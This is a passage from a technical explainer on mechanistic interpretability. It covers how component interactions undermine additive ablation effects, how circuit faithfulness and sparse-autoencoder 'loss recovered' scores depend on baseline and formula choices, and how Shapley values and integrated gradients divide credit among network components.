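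|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

As with Heimersheim and Nanda's gates, removal finds the inputs of an AND gate, restoration finds those of an OR gate, and either one finds those of an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit twice, once by removal and once by restoration. They classify edges found only by removal as AND, edges found only by restoration as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER.

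The classification was tested on the IOI task by removing one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did very little, and removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The AND edges into a component mostly came from heads with different functions, such as the previous token and duplicate token heads that feed an induction head, while OR edges mostly came from heads with the same function.

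The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges varied with the search method. A greedy search, which tests edges one by one, found nearly equal numbers of each. A method that learns which edges to keep found mostly ADDER edges, with similarly few AND and OR edges. A gradient-based method also found few OR edges. Across methods, ADDER gates contributed most to the output. This suggests that a large part of the circuit is additive, but the way Chen and colleagues classify edges weakens this evidence.

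The two searches are matched to return about the same number of edges. If the totals are exactly equal, there must be as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model, because edges found by both searches add equally to each total. The classification also treats interaction as either present or absent, although it varies in degree. With the values 0, 3, 2 and 4, removing A has an effect of 2 and restoring it has an effect of 3. Both searches would probably find A, so it would count as part of an ADDER gate despite the redundancy. A high proportion of ADDER edges therefore shows that few interactions are extreme enough to make one search miss an edge, not that the rest are zero.

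They measured damage by the KL divergence between output distributions, and this choice also affects which components look additive. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in logits. Two identical edges whose effects on the logits add exactly can therefore do about four times as much damage together as one does alone.

### Adjacent and spaced layers

Some of the clearest evidence on both sides comes from a 24-layer language model described in *Elastic-Depth Inference via Fixed-Prefix Layer Looping* (2026). The model can run some of its middle layers twice. At its deepest setting, layers 7 to 18 each run a second time and add more output to the residual stream. Zhang, Ding and colleagues, who trained the model, removed these second-pass outputs, kept the first passes intact, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 1,800 documents.

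They compared the cost of removing three layers' second passes together with the sum of the three separate costs:

| Adjacent layers | Joint cost ÷ sum | Spaced layers | Joint cost ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 33% | 7, 11, 15 | 101% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 18% | 8, 12, 16 | 103% |
| 13, 14, 15 | 15% | 9, 13, 17 | 100% |
| 16, 17, 18 | 29% | 10, 14, 18 | 96% |

Adding the increases in prediction loss from separate removals predicts the increase from joint removal to within 5 percent for the spaced layers, but overestimates it by a factor of three to almost seven for the adjacent layers. A joint increase below the sum indicates synergy here, though it can look like redundancy. In an AND gate, for example, removing one input already causes most of the damage. Removing only layer 10's second pass raised the prediction loss by 7.28 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing the second passes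 of layers 10, 11 and 12 together raised it by only 3.61 thousandths. This means that with layer 10's second pass missing, the other two increased the loss.

Training explains part of this. The model was trained with second passes in layers 7 to 9, 7 to 12, 7 to 15 or 7 to 18, or with none. Removing the second passes of layers 16 to 18 therefore leaves a configuration used in training, while removing only layer 16's does not. But training also never included the later second passes without those of layers 7 to 9, and removing those three together still did only a third as much harm as the three separate removals added together.

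Zhang and colleagues warn that distance may not explain the difference between the adjacent and spaced groups, because the groups contain different layers. Their tests on pairs support this caution, since even adjacent pairs gave very different results. The joint effect of layers 9 and 10 was 97 percent of the sum of their separate effects, but for layers 10 and 11 it was only 47 percent. For layers 9 and 11, it was 114 percent, which indicates redundancy.

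Interactions within a group can also cancel, so that the damage from removing the whole group is close to the sum of the damage from removing each part alone. When Zhang and colleagues removed the second passes of layers 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 together, the damage was 84 percent of that sum, even though removing just the second passes of layers 9 and 11 together did more damage than the sum for those two. The other interactions in the group must have reduced the total by more than this pair increased it. A researcher can therefore predict the damage from removing a whole group accurately and still be wrong about the pairs within it.

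### Interactions across layers

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) studies ablations that edit a component's weights so that it stops writing in a chosen direction. It proves that the interaction between two edited layers equals an average of a mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of one edit changes as the other increases. This result is closely related to the curvature formula for activation patching.

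Khemais tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained model with about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. He searched for an IOI circuit in five instances, each with a different pair of names, and found a measurable interaction between layers in three. For the names Sarah and Tom, the interaction was 0.117 with the paper's sign reversed, so the two components were synergistic. Khemais found no rule that predicts the sign of an interaction from the components' separate effects.

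Ideally, researchers could tell from the weights alone that an interaction must be small. Khemais derived an upper limit on how strongly an attention head can respond to a change at one token, and the limit held at all twelve places tested. But the version of the limit that uses only the weights was typically about 170,000 times the largest response observed. Multiplying such limits across several layers would probably make them useless, so for now researchers have to measure interactions between distant layers directly.

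### Fitting a linear model to ablations

Another way to test additivity is to ablate many random subsets of components and fit a linear model to the results. The model gives each component a fixed effect and predicts the outcome of an ablation by adding the effects of the remaining components. In 2024 Shah, Ilyas and Madry introduced one such method, COAR, which ablates a chosen fraction of a network's components at a time and uses the fitted effects as attributions.

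If the linear model accurately predicts the effects of ablations it wasn't fitted to, additivity is a useful approximation for ablations of that size. But the fit can be excellent even when the interaction is substantial. In the invented model, v(none) = 0, v(A) = 3, v(B) = 2 and v(AB) = 4. Suppose we ablate each component independently in 10 percent of runs. The best linear model assigns 2.1 to A and 1.1 to B, and explains 98 percent of the variance. It predicts that ablating both will reduce v by 3.2, but the actual reduction is 4. If we instead ablate each component in half of the runs, the best linear model assigns 2.5 to A and 1.5 to B.

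The linear model fits well in the first case because both components are missing in only 1 percent of runs, so errors on those runs have little effect on its score. Lewontin made the same objection to small interaction terms in an analysis of variance.

### When effects can be added

Adding separate effects is a reasonable approximation when the baseline is close to the original prompt, or when later components respond almost linearly to the ablated ones. It can also work for components in widely spaced layers, and Gong and colleagues found it accurate for a random set of eleven heads. It is a poor approximation for components that form a chain or back each other up, and circuits contain many components of both kinds. Researchers choose the heads in a circuit because they take part in the same task, so finding additivity in a random set gives little reason to expect it in a circuit.

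Lewontin's warning applies even to the best of these cases. On the IOI task, the removal and restoration rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.919 when the baseline swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. A researcher who used only the first baseline might wrongly conclude that the heads hardly interact. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in the prompt, so the experiment barely varies the information that the induction heads supply. All four induction heads then fall outside the top 26 by removal effect, including one that ranks second when the names are unrelated. The later heads are no less dependent on the induction heads under the swap, but the experiment holds that dependence almost constant, as a population with little variation in environment does for the interaction between genes and environment.

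A test of additivity therefore supports a claim only about similar ablations, with the same baseline and similar prompts. Testing a particular set of components takes one extra ablation per prompt, to compare the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. Finding out which interactions cause a discrepancy takes much more computation. For eleven heads, it could require measuring all 2,048 subsets.

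## What a circuit faithfulness percentage measures

A faithfulness score is the result of an ablation, so it depends on baselines and prompts, just as interactions do. It also depends on the formula. Wang and colleagues obtained their 87 percent by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. This ratio assumes that a circuit explaining nothing would have a logit difference of zero, which may not be true.

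### Where the scale starts

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, start the scale at the score of a model with every component ablated:

faithfulness = (v(circuit) − v(none)) ÷ (v(all) − v(none))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit alone has 3. The plain ratio is 75 percent. If the fully ablated model still has a logit difference of 1, the second formula gives 2 ÷ 3, or 67 percent, and the plain ratio for a circuit with nothing in it would be 25 percent. If the fully ablated model instead has a logit difference of −1, meaning the wrong answer has the higher logit, the second formula gives 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent.

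Miller and colleagues found large differences of this kind on a task in which Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they ablated the whole model using average activations, it was right about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right, because the other athlete always played a different sport.

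Subtracting v(none) helps only if both runs ablate the same kinds of component. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a circuit of MLP neurons by ablating the other neurons from layer 16 onwards, and leaves all the attention heads and earlier MLP layers intact. Its baseline run also ablates those heads and earlier layers, so the score includes whatever they achieve without the circuit.

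For example, suppose performance is 1.0 in the intact model and 0.2 with everything ablated. The heads and early layers alone reach 0.6, and adding the circuit's neurons raises this to 0.9. The reported score would be 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 88 percent, but a circuit with no neurons would score 50 percent. With 0.6 as the baseline, the neurons recover 0.3 of the missing 0.4, or 75 percent.

### A score of 348 percent

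Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden path sentences, which suggest one structure at first and turn out to have another. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the less obvious reading in which "the bill" begins a new clause. They looked for learned features in Pythia-70M that affect the difference between the two continuations' probabilities, then measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuits using the difference between the continuations' logits.

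A circuit of 65 features had a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348 percent, on sentences of this type. A circuit of 155 features scored 20 percent on another type, such as "The guitarist knew the song". In the larger model Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding circuits scored 23 and 7 percent.

Hanna and Mueller think the 348 percent probably means the circuit lacks many of the features that favour the garden-path reading. Leaving out opposing components also raised the IOI circuit's score above 100 percent, which can happen even if no components interact. Suppose some features together add 10 to a logit difference, others together subtract 6, and the fully ablated model has a difference of zero. The full model's difference is then 4. A circuit of only the positive features scores 10 ÷ 4, or 250 percent, and a circuit of only the negative ones scores −150 percent.

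When Hanna and Mueller included features with smaller effects, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 100 percent. Getting close took many hundreds of features, too many for them to interpret by hand. They could still study the most influential features, but they did not claim to have found the whole mechanism.

### The circuit and everything else

In the last example, the two scores of 250 and −150 percent add up to 100 because the effects are additive. In general, if we score a circuit and the rest of the components under study with the baseline-subtracted formula:

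circuit's score + rest's score = 100% − interaction ÷ (v(all) − v(none))

In the first invented model, the total effect is 4 and the interaction is −1, or −25 percent of the total, so the scores of 75 and 50 percent add up to 125 percent. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' IOI experiment, the interaction between the circuit and the other heads was 68 percent of the total effect, so the two scores added up to 32 percent. With the plain ratio, even the scores of additive parts may not add up to 100 percent, because each score includes v(none).

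*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which traces refusal and sycophancy through language models, reports two scores for each circuit: the baseline-subtracted faithfulness, and the loss from ablating only the circuit, divided by the same total effect. Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction between the circuit and everything else, as a share of that total. Researchers can therefore measure this interaction with one extra run per prompt. The paper calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 percent, but a circuit could reach 85 percent even if everything outside it would too, as with the two inputs of an OR gate.

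*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) checks for this by running only the components outside the circuit and measuring how often the model is still right. If the circuit is necessary, accuracy should be close to zero. The paper also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and all 75 circuits ranked at the top. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the circuits' performance, but other good circuits could still exist.

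### Six choices behind one number

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or learned features |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Baseline | Zero, random noise, an average, or activations from another prompt |
| Token positions | Every position, or only those that the circuit specifies |
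| Direction | Ablate on a normal prompt, or restore normal activations on a baseline prompt |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A comparison of seven published studies found that no two had made all six choices the same way. The studies also used different measures of behaviour, such as logit difference and the percentage of correct answers.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. The direction of the intervention also matters, because restoring a circuit's activations on a baseline prompt lets information leave the circuit and reach the output through other components, whereas ablating everything outside the circuit on a normal prompt blocks those routes.

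Miller and colleagues varied three of the choices on the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Using activations from single prompts instead of averages gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating every token position, instead of respecting the positions that Wang and colleagues specified, also lowered the scores.

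The 87 percent came from ablating nodes with averages at the specified positions. But Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their description. That test gave a median score well over 100 percent. Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges if they had seen such a score.

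The score also depended on details that papers seldom discuss. It rose steadily with the number of prompts averaged to produce the baseline; Wang and colleagues had averaged about seven per template. It was also higher for prompts that name the subject first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", than for prompts that name the indirect object first.

### Dividing before or after averaging

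Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Researchers can also calculate a percentage for each prompt and average the percentages. Suppose there are two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Second prompt | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89 percent, while dividing first gives 137.5 percent. Averaging first gives more weight to prompts on which the full model has a large logit difference. Dividing first weights all prompts equally, so a prompt on which the model barely prefers one name over the other can dominate the result.

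Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores on the IOI circuit when they computed a ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios. The middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model's average behaviour, but it matches the model poorly on many individual prompts. Hanna and Mueller also averaged separate ratios, so a few sentences with small denominators may have contributed to their score of 348 percent.

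More recent papers treat this as a sampling problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes between uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts and sensitivity to the researcher's choices, including the baseline. Adding prompts can reduce only the first. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) adds that rephrasing a prompt can produce a substantially different circuit and that scores still vary sharply from one prompt to the next.

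### Two correct circuits for one program

Miller and colleagues tested whether these differences are errors in measuring a circuit that has one true score. They used small transformers compiled with Tracr, for which researchers know the program exactly.

One program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. An attention head in the second layer depends on the position of each token, which it gets from the input through one edge. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing that edge's activation with the one from another prompt changes nothing. Replacing it with zeros destroys the position information. The edge is therefore part of the circuit when the baseline is zero, but not when the baseline comes from another prompt.

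Conmy and colleagues had earlier judged three automatic search methods against the zero-baseline circuit, which they treated as correct. The methods searched using baselines from other prompts, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues made all three methods work with edges and judged them against the circuit for the matching baseline, all three recovered it perfectly. They concluded that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until researchers also choose an ablation method.

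### Jane's alternative genes

Sober's example of Jane shows what kind of quantity a faithfulness score is. Let her genes stand for the circuit and her environment for the rest of the network. The baseline supplies the alternative to each. Jane was 180 cm tall. She would have been 165 cm with her own genes in the alternative environment, and 155 cm with the alternative for both. By the baseline-subtracted formula, the score for her genes is:

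(165 − 155) ÷ (180 − 155) = 40%

Suppose we choose different alternative genes, which would have produced a height of 160 cm in the alternative environment. The score falls to 5 ÷ 20, or 25 percent, although nothing about Jane has changed. The original 40 percent is therefore a ratio of two height differences, both measured relative to an alternative that we chose. It does not mean that her genes supplied 40 percent of her height, or even 40 percent of the last 25 cm.

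Sober measured the difference Jane's genes made by changing them and keeping her actual environment, which corresponds to ablating only the circuit. Faithfulness instead measures what a circuit can do when it receives baseline values from the rest of the network, which corresponds to keeping Jane's genes and changing her environment.

### Does the baseline specify the task?

Miller and colleagues think no single baseline is correct, because the choice of baseline is part of the choice of task. They recommend a baseline of zero if a researcher wants an IOI circuit to include whatever establishes that a name comes next, and an average over similar prompts if the question is only how the model picks the right name. Mueller and colleagues take the same view of baselines taken from other prompts. If the other prompt replaces one name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name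 over a random one. Their benchmark therefore fixes the baseline prompt for every test prompt.

This is a good answer to the complaint that scores from different baselines contradict each other, because the scores measure different things, as comparisons of Jane with different alternatives do. But some of the choices that change the score do not seem to change the task. The IOI task is the same whether the average covers 50 prompts or 100, and whether researchers divide before or after averaging. As baselines, an average over a set of prompts and a single prompt from that set both keep what is constant across the set and disrupt what varies, yet they give different scores.

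Specifying the task also doesn't guarantee that the score favours the better of two circuits. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how close its output probabilities were to the intact model's. They then tested how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, which for most tasks meant how often it gave the same answer. This second test always used baselines from other prompts.

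They ran four automatic search methods on four tasks in pretrained models, including IOI and greater-than, and compared the resulting circuits. The circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second test in 18 percent of pairs when the score's baselines came from other prompts, 28 percent when they were averages, and 41 percent when they were zero. The comparison somewhat favours baselines from other prompts, because the second test uses them too. Most of the mistakes with those baselines were also small, with an average loss of about 1 to 2 percentage points, depending on the search method.

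Geng and colleagues blame the wrong rankings on the altered inputs that a circuit receives during the test. They selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the signals from outside the circuits to their normal values, without changing the circuits. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, also on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of outside connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so an arbitrary one might not have worked. Still, a ranking can depend on a few inputs from outside both circuits, as the ranking of Lewontin's two genotypes depended on the temperature.

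### Scores over many circuit sizes

Most search methods rank edges by importance and keep those above a threshold, so a circuit's score also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. Mueller and colleagues avoid this choice by scoring the search method instead of a single circuit. They measure the faithfulness of the circuits it finds at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size.

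They report two areas on this graph. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, its CPR would be 1 and its CMD would be 0.5. If every circuit matched the model exactly, the CPR would also be 1, but the CMD would be 0.

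*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the components that help a model do well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including components that work against the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for finding those opposing components. If a small circuit contains the most important positive and negative components, their effects may cancel, giving the circuit low faithfulness even though the method identified the right components.

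On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen circuits had a CMD of 0.75. A method whose circuits all scored zero until they included the whole model would get almost exactly the same result, because the benchmark draws a straight line between the last two sizes, 50 and 100 percent. Circuits with less than 10 percent of the edges make up only a tenth of the range, so the small circuits that researchers usually want to interpret have little effect on the areas.

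The choice of baseline also affects these scores. The benchmark tests every circuit using activations from other prompts as the baseline. One gradient-based method had a CMD of 0.03 when it chose edges using the same kind of baseline, and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because matching the baselines makes the search more like the test.

Measuring the exact effect of ablating each edge did not always produce the best circuits. On IOI, this method gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where the best gradient-based approximation scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain the result. They also point out that the method tests edges separately, so it can miss interactions between them.

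*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses CMD to compare methods on Llama 3.1. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates each circuit with six kinds of test, on the grounds that changing a single faithfulness metric can reverse the ranking of methods. One test compares the circuit with random circuits of the same size.

### Loss recovered

Researchers use a similar percentage to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of learned features. They replace the activations at one place in the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the loss recovered by a formula equivalent to this one:

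loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

On the loss recovered metric, a perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that setting the residual stream to zero damages a model so badly that even a very poor autoencoder can score high. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the reconstruction raises it to 3.2, and zeros raise it to 13.0. The loss recovered is 9.8 ÷ 10, or 98 percent. If we used average activations as the baseline and they gave a loss of 5.0, the same autoencoder would score 1.8 ÷ 2, or 90 percent, even though it still adds only 0.2 to the loss.

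The 2024 paper's 16-million-feature autoencoder scored 98.2 percent. The paper favors a different measure, the computation needed to train a language model to the same loss as the original model running on the reconstruction. Unlike the percentage, this measure doesn't depend on how badly the model performs when zeros replace the reconstructed activations.

Recent papers such as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use the zero baseline. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that scores based on a zero baseline can't be compared with scores based on an average. It adds that loss recovered doesn't show which part of the behaviour the autoencoder has missed. An autoencoder could score 98 percent and still lose the information needed for a rare but important task.

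Small changes in a high score are also hard to interpret. In one series of autoencoders in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a hundredfold increase in training data raised loss recovered only from 94.8 to 95.8 percent, while an automated interpretability score for their features rose from 0.687 to 0.763. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, evaluation must include the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and using few features, but measuring that trade-off is not enough on its own.

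Another common score, variance explained, is the share of the variation in a model's activations that an autoencoder reproduces. It can be just as misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96 percent of the variation. But about 99.9 percent of the variation lies along a single direction, which the autoencoders reproduce almost exactly. They leave 33 percent of the variation outside that direction unexplained.

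### A ratio of summed effects

Delisle and Tan also show how much a percentage can change when researchers add up separate ablations. In each of nine models, they took the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage and split each feature's output into a part along the dominant direction and a part outside it. They ablated the whole feature and each part in separate runs, then added up the increases in loss over the 50 features.

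In GPT-2, the total damage for the parts of the features outside the dominant direction was 97.5 percent of the total for the whole features. Delisle and Tan warn that this figure is "a ratio of sums, not a causal decomposition of loss", so it does not show that nearly all of the damage came from outside the dominant direction. The loss does not respond linearly to the two parts of a feature, so their effects need not add up to the effect of the whole feature, and either can be negative. Across the nine models, the ratio ranged from 71 to 107 percent.

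For Qwen-2.5-7B, they also ablated all 50 features at once. These are the increases in loss, in nats per token:

| | Whole features | Part along the direction | Part outside it | Outside ÷ whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 50 separate ablations | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 | 92% |
| All 50 ablated together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 | 35% |

The whole features look almost additive, since the joint damage is within 3 percent of the sum. Yet the share for the outside parts falls from 92 to 35 percent. According to Delisle and Tan, the separate effects are large because several features jointly reproduce the dominant direction while their outside parts largely cancel. Removing one feature upsets that cancellation but barely harms the dominant direction, which the remaining features still mostly reproduce. Removing all of them removes the outside parts along with whatever they were cancelling, so most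 of the damage comes from losing the dominant direction.

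## How the Shapley value divides a behaviour among components

Delisle and Tan's separate effects need not add up to the joint effect because each separate ablation starts from the intact model. Switching components on one after another gives credits that add up, but each component's credit depends on the order. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the winnings of a cooperative game by averaging each player's credit over every possible order.

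### From orders to a formula

In the first invented model, with v(none) = 0, v(A) = 3, v(B) = 2 and v(AB) = 4, there are only two orders:

| Order | Increase from A | Increase from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B, then A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

A's Shapley value is (3 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5, or 62.5 percent of the total, and B's is (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5, or 37.5 percent.

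With n components there are n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The general formula is:

Shapley value of component i = (1 ÷ n!) × sum over all orders of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

P is the set of components that come before i in the order. Many orders share the same P, so *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses an equivalent formula that works with subsets. It averages the increase from adding i over all sets P of the same size, then averages the results over the sizes. For one of 144 heads, the effect of running alone and the effect of being the only head removed therefore each have a weight of 1/144, and the sizes in between make up the rest.

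### Four axioms

Shapley did not just pick averaging as a reasonable compromise. He showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four, which for network components amount to these:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the full effect, v(all) − v(none). |
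| Symmetry | Two components get equal shares if adding either one to any set of the others always has the same effect. |
| Null player | A component gets zero if it never changes the behaviour, whatever else is running. |
| Additivity across games | If one value function is the sum of two others, each component's share of the sum is the sum of its two shares. |

The last axiom doesn't assume that components are additive. A "game" here is a value function, such as the logit difference on one prompt, and the axiom concerns adding up games, not components. In this example, A and B are redundant on the first prompt and synergistic on the second:

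| | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Second prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

A component's shares on the two prompts add up to its share of the sum, even though the components interact on both prompts. Its percentage of the sum is not necessarily the average of its percentages on each prompt. A has 62.5 percent on the first prompt and 50 percent on the second, which average 56 percent, but it has 58 percent of the sum.

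Ghorbani and Zou give a practical reason for wanting this property. Several hospitals might use the same model but be unable to share patient data. Each could calculate each component's share on its own data, and the model's developers could add up the results.

### Splitting each interaction equally

We can also calculate the Shapley value without listing any orders. We give each component the effect it has alone, then divide every interaction equally among the components involved. In the invented model the interaction is −1, so A gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and B gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

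With three components there is also a three-way interaction, which is whatever remains of the full effect after we subtract the three separate effects and the three pairwise interactions. A's share is then:

A's effect alone + ½ (AB interaction) + ½ (AC interaction) + ⅓ (ABC interaction)

The equal split follows from the axioms. In a game that consists of a single interaction, the value is a fixed amount when every component in a group is running and zero otherwise. Components outside the group are null players and get zero. Those inside are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and by efficiency those shares add up to the fixed amount. Apart from the constant v(none), any value function is a sum of such games, so additivity across games determines all the shares.

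*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a shortened version of this calculation to decide which attention heads to remove from a model. It gives each head its own term plus half of each pairwise interaction that includes it, and ignores larger groups. The terms measure how varied the heads' attention patterns are, not the effect of ablating the heads.

Ignoring interactions among more than two components can give seriously wrong results when components are redundant. Suppose that any one of three identical components is enough to produce a behaviour worth 1. Each has an effect of 1 alone, each pairwise interaction is −1, and the three-way interaction is 1. The full calculation gives each component 1 − ½ − ½ + ⅓ = ⅓, but leaving out the three-way term gives each of them zero.

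### Credit for name movers and their backups

Removing one component at a time would also give those three components zero. The IOI circuit has a milder version of the same problem. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the losses from ablating the name movers and the backups separately add up to only 45 percent of the loss from ablating both groups together.

If we treat each group as one player and leave everything else running, the Shapley values are:

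| | Loss when ablated first | Loss when ablated second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Backups | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Total | 0.58 | 2.02 | 1.30 |

The shares now account for the whole joint loss, with 49 percent for the name movers and 51 percent for the backups. We also no longer have to choose an order of ablation. The name movers would have received 22 percent if ablated first and 77 percent if ablated second.

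The backups get as much credit as the name movers although they write much less in the intact model. This is because the calculation includes runs in which the name movers are missing.

### Sampling the orders

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a separate run for almost every subset of the components, and n components have 2ⁿ subsets. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026), which divides the energy a language model uses among the requests it serves together, counts 255 runs for eight players and about 4.3 billion for 32. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require about 2 × 10⁴³ runs.

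Researchers therefore estimate the Shapley value by sampling. They draw a random order, ablate the components one by one in that order, and record the change each time. For n components, this takes about n runs and gives one measurement per component. Averaging each component's measurements over many random orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. The changes within each order add up to the full effect, so the estimated shares do too, even after a single order.

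The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. In the invented model, A's increase is 3 in half the orders and 2 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The standard error of A's share is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000.

Sometimes a researcher needs a guaranteed range, for example to decide whether a head is harmful. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, use this limit on the error:

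error ≤ s × √(2 log(3/δ) ÷ t) + 3R log(3/δ) ÷ t

Here t is the number of samples, s is their standard deviation, R is the range of possible values, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. Held and Yang set R to 1 and δ to 0.1. If the effect of a head on accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the limit is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 samples and 0.13 points after 10,000. The limit at 1,000 samples is over 30 times the standard error because it has to allow for rare, large effects that may not appear in the sample.

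Large networks also need shortcuts. Ghorbani and Zou stop ablating components in a given order once the network's accuracy is so low that further ablations hardly matter. They also concentrate their samples on components whose place among the 100 most important is uncertain. In a small image model with 2,976 components, this second shortcut reduced the samples per component from around 100,000 to under 10,000 in most cases, and the results had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those of ordinary sampling.

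Held and Yang adopted both ideas but changed the stopping rule. They stop removing heads once fewer than half are still running, which favours the effects that heads have in a nearly intact model. This weakens the Shapley value's correction for redundancy. If two heads are perfect backups for each other, a head gets credit only when its backup has already been removed, which happens in half of all orders. If the average covers only the measurements made before the stopping point, it happens in about a quarter of them, so the two heads share half of their joint effect instead of all of it.

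### Integrated gradients

Another way to avoid testing subsets is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to divide a network's output among its inputs. To apply it to components, we move them all together from their baseline values to their normal values in small steps. At each step we measure how sensitive the output is to each component, and then we average each component's sensitivity over the steps.

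Let a and b describe the states of A and B, where 0 is the baseline and 1 is normal. Suppose the output is:

f = 3a + 2b − ab

Setting a and b to 0 or 1 reproduces the four measurements in the invented model. As both components are turned up together, the sensitivity to a, which is 3 − b, falls steadily from 3 to 2 and averages 2.5. The sensitivity to b falls from 2 to 1 and averages 1.5, and these two averages equal the Shapley values.

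The Shapley value and integrated gradients match here because f changes linearly when we vary either component and hold the other fixed. Networks are rarely this linear between the baseline and the normal state. For both f = ab and f = a²b, the output is 1 when both components are normal and 0 when either is at its baseline, so the Shapley value gives each component half. Integrated gradients also gives each half for ab, but for a²b it gives two thirds to A and one third to B. These shares still add up to the full effect, but they depend on intermediate states that an ordinary ablation never produces.

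### Filters in image models

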